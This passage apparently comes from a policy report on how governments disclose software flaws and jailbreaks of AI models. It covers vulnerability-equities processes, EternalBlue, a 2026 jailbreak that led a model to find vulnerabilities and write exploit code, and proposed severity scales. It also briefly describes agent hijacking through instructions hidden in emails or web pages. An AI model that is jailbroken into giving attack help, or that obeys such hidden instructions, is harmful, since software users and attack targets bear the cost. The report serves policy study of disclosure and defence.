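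Rivals also have AI models that can find flaws. Aspen Digital (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading models, and that a researcher has already used Kimi K3 to find new flaws. Both models are open-weight, so if the gap holds, a flaw that only the best American model can find today could be found by anyone with enough computing power about half a year from now. RAND's 5.7% rediscovery rate now looks low for widely used software, and a plan to keep an AI-discovered flaw secret for five years looks unrealistic.

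Reporting every flaw at once can overwhelm maintainers. According to Aspen Digital, several asked Anthropic to slow down because they lacked the people to write fixes. A flaw can therefore stay dangerous long after the right person learns of it.

### How quickly people find jailbreaks

A skilled team can find a jailbreak in a working day, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using only combinations of simple, public techniques. They also mention a more recent universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

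These results show how soon someone finds a jailbreak, but not the rediscovery rate, which is how often two people find the same one. The 2017 studies measured that rate only for software, and their percentages should not be applied to jailbreaks. Measuring it for jailbreaks would be difficult because researchers would need a rule for when two differently worded jailbreaks count as the same, and access to reports that bounty programmes keep confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to collect jailbreak reports and publish how frequent and severe jailbreaks are and how long repairs take. That body could also count how often different people report the same jailbreak.

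For many models, it may not matter much whether an attacker finds the same jailbreak that was kept secret. If a model has 200 equally findable jailbreaks that all unlock the same dangerous help, an attacker who finds five of them has only a 2.5% chance of finding any particular one, but gets the help anyway, so hiding that one protects nobody. Reporting it would not achieve much either, unless the developer used the report to block a whole class of similar attacks. On a model where each jailbreak takes an expert many hours to find, there are probably fewer substitutes, so keeping one secret matters more.

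### Transfer between American and Chinese models

The two jailbreaks that CERT/CC published in 2025 are the clearest evidence that jailbreaks transfer between the two countries' models. Two cases cannot show how common such transfer is, and these are probably not typical. Someone whose jailbreak works on only one product can write to that developer and has less need for a coordinator, so CERT/CC is likely to see an unusually large share of jailbreaks that transfer.

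Transfer also depends on how well each developer has protected its model. An old jailbreak for an American model may still work on a Chinese one, as happened with DeepSeek's R1, while a new jailbreak for a weakly protected Chinese model fails against stronger American safeguards. But a developer's nationality is a poor guide to whether a jailbreak will transfer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a large haul from only two of the four models, which suggests that leading developers differ considerably. A finder has to test each model and retest it after an update.

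A jailbreak that works on every model unlocks different things in each, because the models differ in ability. After the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic described its tests of the Fable 5 jailbreak on other, less capable commercial models. Aspen Digital read this as an indirect challenge to the restrictions. If weaker models would give an attacker the same help, keeping the strongest model's flaw secret protects very little.

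A jailbreak that works on several models is probably also harder to keep secret. Suppose the people testing any one model have a 10% chance of finding a certain jailbreak within a year. If it works on three models with separate groups of testers, the chance that at least one group finds it is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%.

### What transfer means for the finder

When an American tester sends a Chinese developer a working jailbreak, the developer's staff can also try it on American models. The risk is greatest when the jailbreak is hard to find and American developers have not yet blocked it. The risk is slight when the jailbreak is already public, like the old one FAR.AI reused against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A researcher in China faces the same problem, since a report to OpenAI could expose Alibaba's or Moonshot's models. Either tester can reduce the risk by first testing models from their own country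 and warning the developers whose models fail.

If the tester tells nobody, so that the Chinese company can't fix the flaw, the American models with the same weakness also stay open to anyone who finds it. Where those models are more capable, an attacker may gain more from them than from the Chinese one, so the tester's own side could bear most of the harm. The tester could tell only the American developers, who could then protect their users without the Chinese company learning of the flaw. But every engineer who works on those fixes would know of a jailbreak that still works on the Chinese model, and any of them could leak it.

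## How do governments decide whether to disclose or keep a software flaw?

The United States, Britain and Australia all presume that their agencies will tell a software maker about a flaw, but let them keep it secret when officials judge that its intelligence value outweighs the risk. The United States has published its rules in some detail but not the results, so outsiders cannot tell how often its agencies disclose flaws rather than keep them secret. The American rules allow disclosure to foreign companies, but the criteria officials weigh tend to favour secrecy when few Americans use the product.

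### How the American process began

The U.S. government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process dates from 2010. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision, and one agency can have stakes on both sides. The National Security Agency (NSA), for example, spies on foreign communications and helps protect American systems. A redacted copy of the original policy, *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), shows that some agencies already had their own procedures but the government had no common one. The policy applied to hardware and software on government networks. If the board overseeing decisions could not agree, it was to decide by majority vote, and a losing agency could appeal.

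US agencies mostly ignored the disclosure policy for several years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the newsletter Zero Day that the NSA had internally reviewed the flaws it knew about without bringing the decisions to the National Security Council. EFF, the digital rights group that sued to get the policy released, called the process "something of a dead letter" between 2010 and 2014.

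The Heartbleed flaw forced the US government to discuss publicly how it decides whether to disclose software flaws. Heartbleed had been in the OpenSSL encryption library since 2012, and Bloomberg reported in April 2014 that the NSA had known about it for two years and exploited it. The intelligence agencies denied this. According to *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014), the White House said the government should disclose flaws unless it had a clear national security or law enforcement need to keep them secret.

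Two weeks later, in *Heartbleed*, Daniel (2014) published nine questions he wanted answered whenever an agency proposed keeping a flaw secret. Four were about the danger: how much the economy and critical systems used the product, whether leaving the flaw unrepaired created a significant risk, how much harm an enemy or criminal could do with it, and whether the government would notice if someone else exploited it. Two were about how badly the government needed the intelligence and whether there was another way to get it. The others were whether the government could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it, how likely someone else was to find it, and whether anyone could repair it or limit the damage.

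Daniel described the process as biased towards disclosure but did not say how much weight each answer carries. The question about brief use shows that the government can disclose a flaw after exploiting it, so its disclosure statistics may include flaws it has already exploited.

The Trump administration published a new charter on 15 November 2017. Dark Reading (2017) linked its release to demands for openness after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA attack tools. The charter is still the main public account of how the process works.

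### From discovery to decision

A flaw qualifies for review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that learns of it starts the process.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency describes the flaw and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
| Notice | A secretariat at the NSA informs the other agencies | One business day |
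| Response | Agencies with a stake agree or object | Five business days |
| Discussion | Experts from the disagreeing agencies look for a consensus | Seven business days |
| Decision | The Equities Review Board seeks agreement, then votes if necessary | Monthly meetings, or sooner if urgent |
| Disclosure | The submitting agency normally tells the vendor | Seven business days where possible |
| Later review | The board reconsiders a flaw it has kept | Every year |

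The board has representatives from ten departments and agencies: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and the FBI through the Justice Department. The board has no company or public representatives.

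The board tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by majority vote. An agency with a stake can contest the result, which sends the dispute up through the National Security Council's procedures. Otherwise, the decision becomes final. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting a flaw it has kept secret, the agencies have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

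The board also has options between full disclosure and secrecy. It can circulate advice on reducing the danger without describing the flaw, restrict how agencies use it, or inform allied governments in secret. It can also inform the vendor indirectly, though the charter does not explain how. An indirect warning might suit a flaw in a Chinese product, because the company could fix it without learning that an American agency had found it. There is no public record of the board doing this.

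### What the board weighs, and whether foreign vendors count differently

The charter lists four groups of considerations. The first, defence, covers how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could cause, how likely others are to find it, and whether users would install a patch. Installation matters because attackers can study a patch to learn about the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it.

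The second group covers the flaw's operational value to intelligence, the military and law enforcement. Officials consider what the government could gain from the flaw, whether it has alternatives, and whether disclosure would expose its sources or methods. The other two groups cover how the government's relations with industry and with other countries would be affected if it became public that the government knew about the flaw.

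None of this makes a vendor's nationality a reason to refuse disclosure. Concern for foreign relations could lead a government to tell a foreign company about a flaw, if hiding it would anger an ally, or to stay silent, if disclosure would reveal an operation. The charter also covers information technology generally, while the 2010 policy applied mainly to products on government networks.

Where a product's users live is likely to matter much more than where its developer is based. Suppose the NSA finds one flaw in a Chinese-made router common in American homes and another in an office program used almost entirely by Chinese government departments. The router flaw endangers Americans, so the defensive case for disclosure is strong. The office program flaw gives the NSA access to an intelligence target and exposes few Americans, so the board would probably keep that flaw secret. A Chinese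 company may also have to pass the report to its government, which is another reason not to tell it.

Even for the router, the board's estimate could be badly wrong. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that vendors themselves struggle to judge these risks. Microsoft may know how many direct customers use a piece of code but not how many other companies have built it into medical devices or banking machines. Officials would probably know even less about a foreign product, particularly if resellers sell it under other names.

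### Flaws the board may never consider

Agreements with outside partners can restrict what the government may disclose. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, flaws are exempt from review if the government bought them under non-disclosure agreements or received them from foreign agencies under similar terms. A seller who wants to offer the same flaw to several customers has a reason to demand secrecy, because a fix would make the flaw worthless to the others.

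The charter is less definite, allowing exceptions for partner agreements and sensitive operations but putting the details in a classified annex. An agency must report each excepted flaw to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many each agency has excepted. The board, but not the public, can therefore see whether exceptions are increasing. If agencies buy many of their most useful flaws under secrecy agreements, even a board that strongly favours disclosure could have little effect on how many flaws they keep.

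Another exception covers flaws found by security researchers or during the response to an attack, which do not need a board decision if the plan is to disclose them quickly. Third Way, a Washington think tank, likewise separates the equities process from agencies' coordinated disclosure policies for reports from the public. An American who asks a civilian agency to tell a vendor about a software flaw should therefore not set off a debate about exploiting it, but someone who sells the flaw to an intelligence agency cannot expect the same.

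### What the published numbers leave out

The best-known statistic comes from the NSA, which said in *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015) that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products "made or used in the United States". Vendors had fixed some of the others before the NSA contacted them, and the agency kept the rest secret for national security reasons.

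It is unclear what period the 91% figure covers. The NSA used the word "historically", but Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) reported that the agency's director, Michael Rogers, had given 91% as the figure for the previous year. The timing of disclosure is a bigger problem, because a flaw that the NSA exploited for three years and then reported could count as disclosed. The Japan Times (2015) reported that, according to current and former officials, the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before telling vendors.

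EFF also objected that the 91% figure left out flaws that never entered the NSA's review. The figure covers only products made or used in the United States, so the NSA could keep every flaw it found in Chinese products that nobody in America uses without changing the 91%. The statistic therefore can't show how the agency treats developers in rival countries.

The only annual count of disclosed flaws comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Through the process, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The intelligence agencies do not record how many of the flaws vendors repaired, although Congress requires that number too.

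The disclosure rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many flaws the government kept. The 39 it disclosed would be about 91% of the total if it kept four others that year, but about 9% if it kept 390. The count also does not separate American vendors from foreign ones, or serious flaws from minor ones.

The ten older flaws show that the board sometimes reverses itself, but not why. The flaws may have lost their intelligence value, or the government may have seen someone else exploiting them. If the second explanation is right, these cases would help measure how often rivals find the same flaws. Moussouris drew the less comforting conclusion that each time one of these flaws came up for annual review, members must have decided that the risk had not grown enough to stop using it.

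Congress receives a fuller classified report that includes the number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 appendix, told Zero Day that the public still does not know how often agencies focused on attack outvote those focused on defence. The law requires public appendices going back to 2018, but only the 2023 one was available when Zero Day wrote about it in early 2025. No count for a later year appears to have been published.

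### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker take over a computer remotely. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and gained a great deal of intelligence from it. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone had obtained the exploit, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

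WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, began spreading through the EternalBlue exploit on 12 May. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. NotPetya followed on 27 June, using the same exploit along with stolen passwords. It destroyed data at companies around the world and caused damage that a White House official later put at about $10 billion. The United States attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia's military.

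Critics of stockpiling argue that the NSA's decision exposed people to these attacks without giving them a say. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that recent incidents had shown how easily stockpiling can go wrong without proper policies. An earlier warning would have given Windows users years, rather than weeks, to install the fix. The leak also gave criminals a working attack tool, which is much more useful to them than a description of a flaw.

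People who defend keeping flaws secret point out that the patch was available 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Many victims had not installed it, and some might not have done so even with an earlier warning. Disclosing the flaw immediately would also have deprived the NSA of years of intelligence. They think the NSA's mistake was failing to protect the tool.

The defenders are right that disclosure would not have protected everyone, particularly since NotPetya could also spread through stolen passwords. But 59 days is little time to install the patch for a hospital that must test every update, and several more years would surely have left fewer Windows machines exposed. Governments deciding whether to keep a flaw secret also have to consider the risk of theft, since someone stole EternalBlue from the agency that was supposed to guard it.

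The equities process itself is much harder to judge from this case. The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, so it had the exploit by about 2012, when agencies were barely following the process. The public does not know whether the board considered the flaw after 2014. The board may have made a bad decision, or an important flaw may never have reached it.

In January 2020, by contrast, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows 10's cryptographic code and publicly took credit for finding it. Loomis and Scott (2021), in *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*, explained that attackers could have used the flaw to disguise malicious software as legitimate Microsoft code, and called the public announcement unusual. The case shows that the NSA will give up a powerful flaw in an American product, but one well-publicised disclosure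 is little evidence about the flaws it keeps.

### Would a stronger process help?

In *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016), published a year before EternalBlue leaked, former National Security Council officials Schwartz and Knake argued for strengthening the process. They said the government could keep its methods of finding flaws secret while publishing how many it found, how many it disclosed and how long it kept the others. They also wanted a formal presidential order, a secretariat at the Department of Homeland Security instead of the NSA, and an end to agreements that prevent the government from disclosing flaws it buys.

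Schwartz and Knake's argument rests partly on trust. Vendors and the public can't check individual decisions, so they need evidence that someone outside the intelligence agencies has a real say. The 2017 charter partly met this demand by publishing the board's membership and criteria. However, the secretariat stayed at the NSA, and secrecy agreements remained a ground for exceptions. The single disclosure count for 2023 also falls well short of the numbers Schwartz and Knake wanted.

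Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of Britain's signals intelligence agency, rejected the basic approach in a 2016 essay, *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*. They argued that the process treats each flaw separately, even though intelligence agencies combine flaws and tools into operations that take years to prepare. Once a flaw is public, a target can search old records for signs of its use and uncover past spying. Disclosure may also do little for security if rivals hold different flaws and the software has many more.

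Aitel's blog, CyberSecPolitics (2016), had already attacked Schwartz and Knake's paper for oversimplifying. It argued that an equities process assumes the country has a coherent cyber strategy, which the United States arguably lacked. Without such a strategy, a review board can follow every step and still have no consistent way to weigh an intelligence gain against a risk to the public.

Some reformers' proposals also drew criticism from people who wanted to keep the process. Hennessey (2016), in *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy*, found several of Schwartz and Knake's recommendations useful but considered others counterproductive. Banning secrecy agreements, for example, would close a large gap in the board's authority, but sellers might then take their flaws to governments that accept their terms.

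Aitel and Tait's argument that disclosure can expose past operations is strong for flaws an agency has already used, but much weaker for flaws nobody has used. The charter does instruct officials to consider sources and methods. Their claim that disclosure achieves little depends on how often others find the same flaws, and AI is probably making that more common. None of their objections is a good reason to hide the totals. A yearly count of flaws kept would let Congress and the public see whether the promised bias towards disclosure exists, without revealing to a target which product to search.

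### Britain and Australia

Carnegie Endowment (2017) could find few public details about Britain's process. GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, published an account of it in November 2018. The British process also starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first. The panel includes staff from the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects British systems. If the panel cannot agree, the case goes to an Equity Board, which brings in other departments as needed.

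The cyber security centre's chief executive oversees the process and can refer exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and then the Foreign Secretary. At least once a year, GCHQ reviews the flaws it has kept secret. Britain gives fewer departments a role in the final decision than the United States does, but has an official responsible for defence oversee the process. It also has a stronger outside check, because the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews whether GCHQ follows the process.

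Britain's process also excludes flaws in products that vendors no longer support and flaws that a partner country has already considered and then shared. The American charter allows exceptions for flaws that come with conditions from foreign partners. A flaw shared among allies may therefore get a full review only in the country that found it, even though people in all the allied countries use the product.

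Australia's signals intelligence agency published a shorter set of principles in 2019. It too discloses flaws by default and keeps one secret only if it decides that the national interest favours doing so. The agency makes that decision itself, and an independent inspector-general can examine it. Australia has no equivalent of the American board, where the Commerce or Treasury Department can argue for companies and consumers.

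### The American process since 2025

The 2017 charter appears to still be in force. Congress requires reports on the process but has not written it into law, so a president can change it by notifying the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, warned in Zero Day's article that the second Trump administration might reverse the default and keep flaws secret unless it had a reason to disclose them. No public document shows that it has done so. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws, but *Policy Pulse* (2026) noted that the order specified no process for disclosing flaws that AI systems find.

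AI may force a change to the equities process anyway. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The process requires officials to consider each flaw individually. If agencies submitted 6,000 AI-discovered flaws a year and disagreed about 5% of them, the board would have to settle 25 disputes at each monthly meeting. It could delegate more decisions or disclose whole classes of flaw automatically, but individual flaws would then get less consideration.

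The flood could also leave governments with fewer secret flaws to use, as *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September. This could make officials either more or less willing to disclose. A secret flaw is worth less if others will soon discover it, which favours disclosure. But if most flaws are disappearing, an agency may be more reluctant to give up the few that still work against an important target.

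Daniel now wants to replace the arrangement he once defended. In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* that the coming surge of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to how the United States keeps flaws for offensive operations. Any replacement for the current process will need a faster way to disclose flaws that agencies don't intend to use, so that officials can spend their time on the much smaller number that an agency wants to keep.

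## How do governments handle reports of jailbreaks?

The United States has written rules for deciding what to do with a software flaw, but no public equivalent for jailbreaks. In June 2026, officials heard about a jailbreak of an American model, Claude Fable 5, and the next day issued an order that took the model offline worldwide. Government testers publish their results when they find weak safeguards in Chinese models, and there is no public evidence that they warn the developers first. The government has since opened a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds in software, but its public descriptions do not mention jailbreaks.

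### Fable 5, from release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, so its safeguards had to prevent ordinary users from accessing the model's hacking capabilities. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the release several times and officials had not objected.

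Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day.

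On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut everyone off.

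Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. The company then worked with the government on a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

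### What each side said

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's case in a post described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". He also argued that Anthropic had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could not reasonably call a way around the safeguards minor.

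Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of it. The company said the flaws it uncovered were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to every developer. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft security strategist, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained, because the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need.

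Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. People familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had expressed concern about every leading model, not just Anthropic's. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If that is right, Amazon was answering a request and may not have been seeking a shutdown. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

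Officials were worried about what Mythos could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was judging what this particular jailbreak had unlocked. One official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. Anthropic's approach is a better guide to the immediate danger, although a small gap in the safeguards can lead to a larger one. Officials could have tested the claim that other models gave the same help before ordering a worldwide shutdown, but they had given themselves about a day.

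The government was also worried about Anthropic before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The agency was concerned about the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted.

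### Tests on weaker models, and the suspicion about China

Amazon's jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. These were Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and five Claude models, including the small Haiku 4.5.

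The Kimi result weakens the case for the export order. If a Chinese model could already do everything in Amazon's report, keeping foreigners off Fable 5 did not deprive a Chinese attacker of that help. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the answer, and its comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, not what a more determined attacker might have got from the same jailbreak. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

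Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported another possible motive for the order. A single unnamed person said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

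The suspicion remains unconfirmed, and some coverage changed it. Albergotti reported only that the group was suspected of having access to Mythos, but Nolan wrote that it had reportedly used Amazon's jailbreak. An intruder with direct access to Mythos would not need to jailbreak Fable 5, and fixing the jailbreak would not keep the intruder out. Tom's Hardware noted that outsiders had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos in April using information from a data breach.

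### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

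- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody can repair the jailbreak soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

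This rule explains Anthropic's two verdicts on Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have scored high for capability gain in December 2021 but would score zero today. A jailbreak's level can therefore fall even if no one fixes the model.

Other countries' models affect the score too, because the comparison includes any widely available AI system. If an open-weight Chinese model will already help with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 gives an attacker nothing new. Since the best Chinese open-weight models appear to trail the leading models by only months, some serious jailbreaks could drop to CJS-0 within a year.

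The score also depends on what the finder does with the jailbreak. A jailbreak gets zero for discoverability if a trusted person keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is public, so publishing it could move it up a level even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. The rule about repairs would matter most for open-weight models, though Anthropic designed the scale around its own hosted model.

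Amazon's jailbreak would probably have been CJS-0, based on Anthropic's own test results. Anthropic, the company at the centre of the dispute, therefore helped write a scale that supports its side. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still sensible, but someone other than the developer should do the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but propose an independent body that would grade reports, then tell every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time. They also want developers to agree on similar scales for other dangers, since this one covers only cyberattacks.

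### The CNAS proposal

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a similar set of criteria, which it calls universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth refers to whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or throughout a long task that an AI agent carries out by itself.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
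| What can an attacker newly do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work for? | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Universality, including across subjects |
| Does it last through a long task? | No separate criterion | Depth |
| How much work does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate criterion |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for one question may fail over the many steps of a real cyberattack. Anthropic's scale has the advantage of turning its criteria into a level, while CNAS leaves officials to weigh its criteria themselves. CNAS also covers biological, chemical and other dangers.

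The larger part of the CNAS proposal is a permanent process that CAISI and the NSA would run. They would receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other developers' models, rate its severity and inform the rest of the government. The response would depend on the rating and could be a simple repair, identity checks for users, a complete shutdown, or help for the organisations most likely to be attacked. CAISI and the NSA would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

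Such a process would have given officials the comparison with other models that they lacked on 12 June. It would also give the government power to authorise publication, which finders might dislike. The proposed testing would reveal when a jailbreak also works on a Chinese model, but CNAS does not explain what should happen then. The plan provides only for sharing information within the US government.

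The NSA's role could make this harder, because some model vulnerabilities would be useful for spying. In agent hijacking, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent that reads it follows them. If the NSA learned how to hijack agents built on a Chinese model, it would have a reason not to tell the developer.

### Executive Order 14409 and GOLD EAGLE

President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to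 other trusted partners.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing of model releases. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate export powers to require government approval for foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic fits with the order's voluntary approach and how it might affect companies' willingness to comply.

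The order also required the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. It is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm they are real, and organise repairs. The government named it GOLD EAGLE and announced its launch on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities.

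CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a new platform for outside reports, which the government developed with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. The clearinghouse will also use advanced models, including Mythos, to search for flaws. Its long-term funding is unclear, as the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

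### Where a model flaw would go

The order limits the clearinghouse to "software vulnerabilities", and the platform accepts reports of flaws that people discover with AI. A bug in the program that runs a model would probably qualify, including a bug in a Chinese program if American companies use it. A jailbreak of the model itself does not obviously qualify. The Congressional Research Service describes the clearinghouse's scope more broadly, as "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", but neither the order nor the White House announcement mentions jailbreaks.

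Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks of its models and, separately, to take part in the clearinghouse. The first promise doesn't show that the clearinghouse accepts jailbreak reports. Extending the clearinghouse to cover them might be fairly easy, because Carnegie Mellon is involved and its CERT/CC already handles such reports. The government would still have to decide whether foreign developers should be told.

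The Vulnerabilities Equities Process could cover some model flaws, including those in foreign models. A secret way to hijack AI agents would fit its charter fairly well. It is less clear whether a jailbreak would fit, and one already posted on social media certainly would not. There is no public record of an agency putting any model flaw through the process.

### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

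CAISI and the UK institute do most of the government testing related to jailbreaks. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is American industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to major models before and after release. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

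The UK institute tests American models before release and also develops new ways to attack them. It jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak to longer agent tasks within days, according to CNAS. Anthropic reported these results when it launched the model, and no shutdown followed. The public record doesn't show whether the British jailbreak was more or less serious than Amazon's. But Anthropic received the British results through an established testing arrangement, in which successful attacks are expected, whereas cabinet officials learned of Amazon's jailbreak in a phone call.

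### Did CAISI tell the Chinese developers?

CAISI has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, including one with UK AISI. The best known is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered abilities, censorship and adoption, while its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covered only abilities and cost. CAISI assessed safeguards again in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and in the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

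| Model | Published | Result for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | Answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | None published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None published |
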